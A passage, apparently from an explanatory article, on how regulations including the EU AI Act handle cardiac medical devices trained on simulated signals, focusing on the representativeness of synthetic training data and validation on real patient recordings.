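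None of these documents sets separate requirements for a device trained on simulated signals. The AI Act's article on data, as adopted in 2024, mentions synthetic data only as an alternative to sensitive personal data when developers look for bias. A developer therefore has to show that the simulator is credible and also test the device on representative clinical recordings. The hardest requirement to interpret is that the *training* data be representative. A simulated set can include every age, sex and heart size in the right proportions and still contain no heart with a scar. It can also deliberately over-represent rare diseases, with good reason. The rules give no method for judging either case, so for now developers have to make their own argument to the regulator. The most convincing evidence they can offer is accuracy on real patients of the kind missing from the simulated data.
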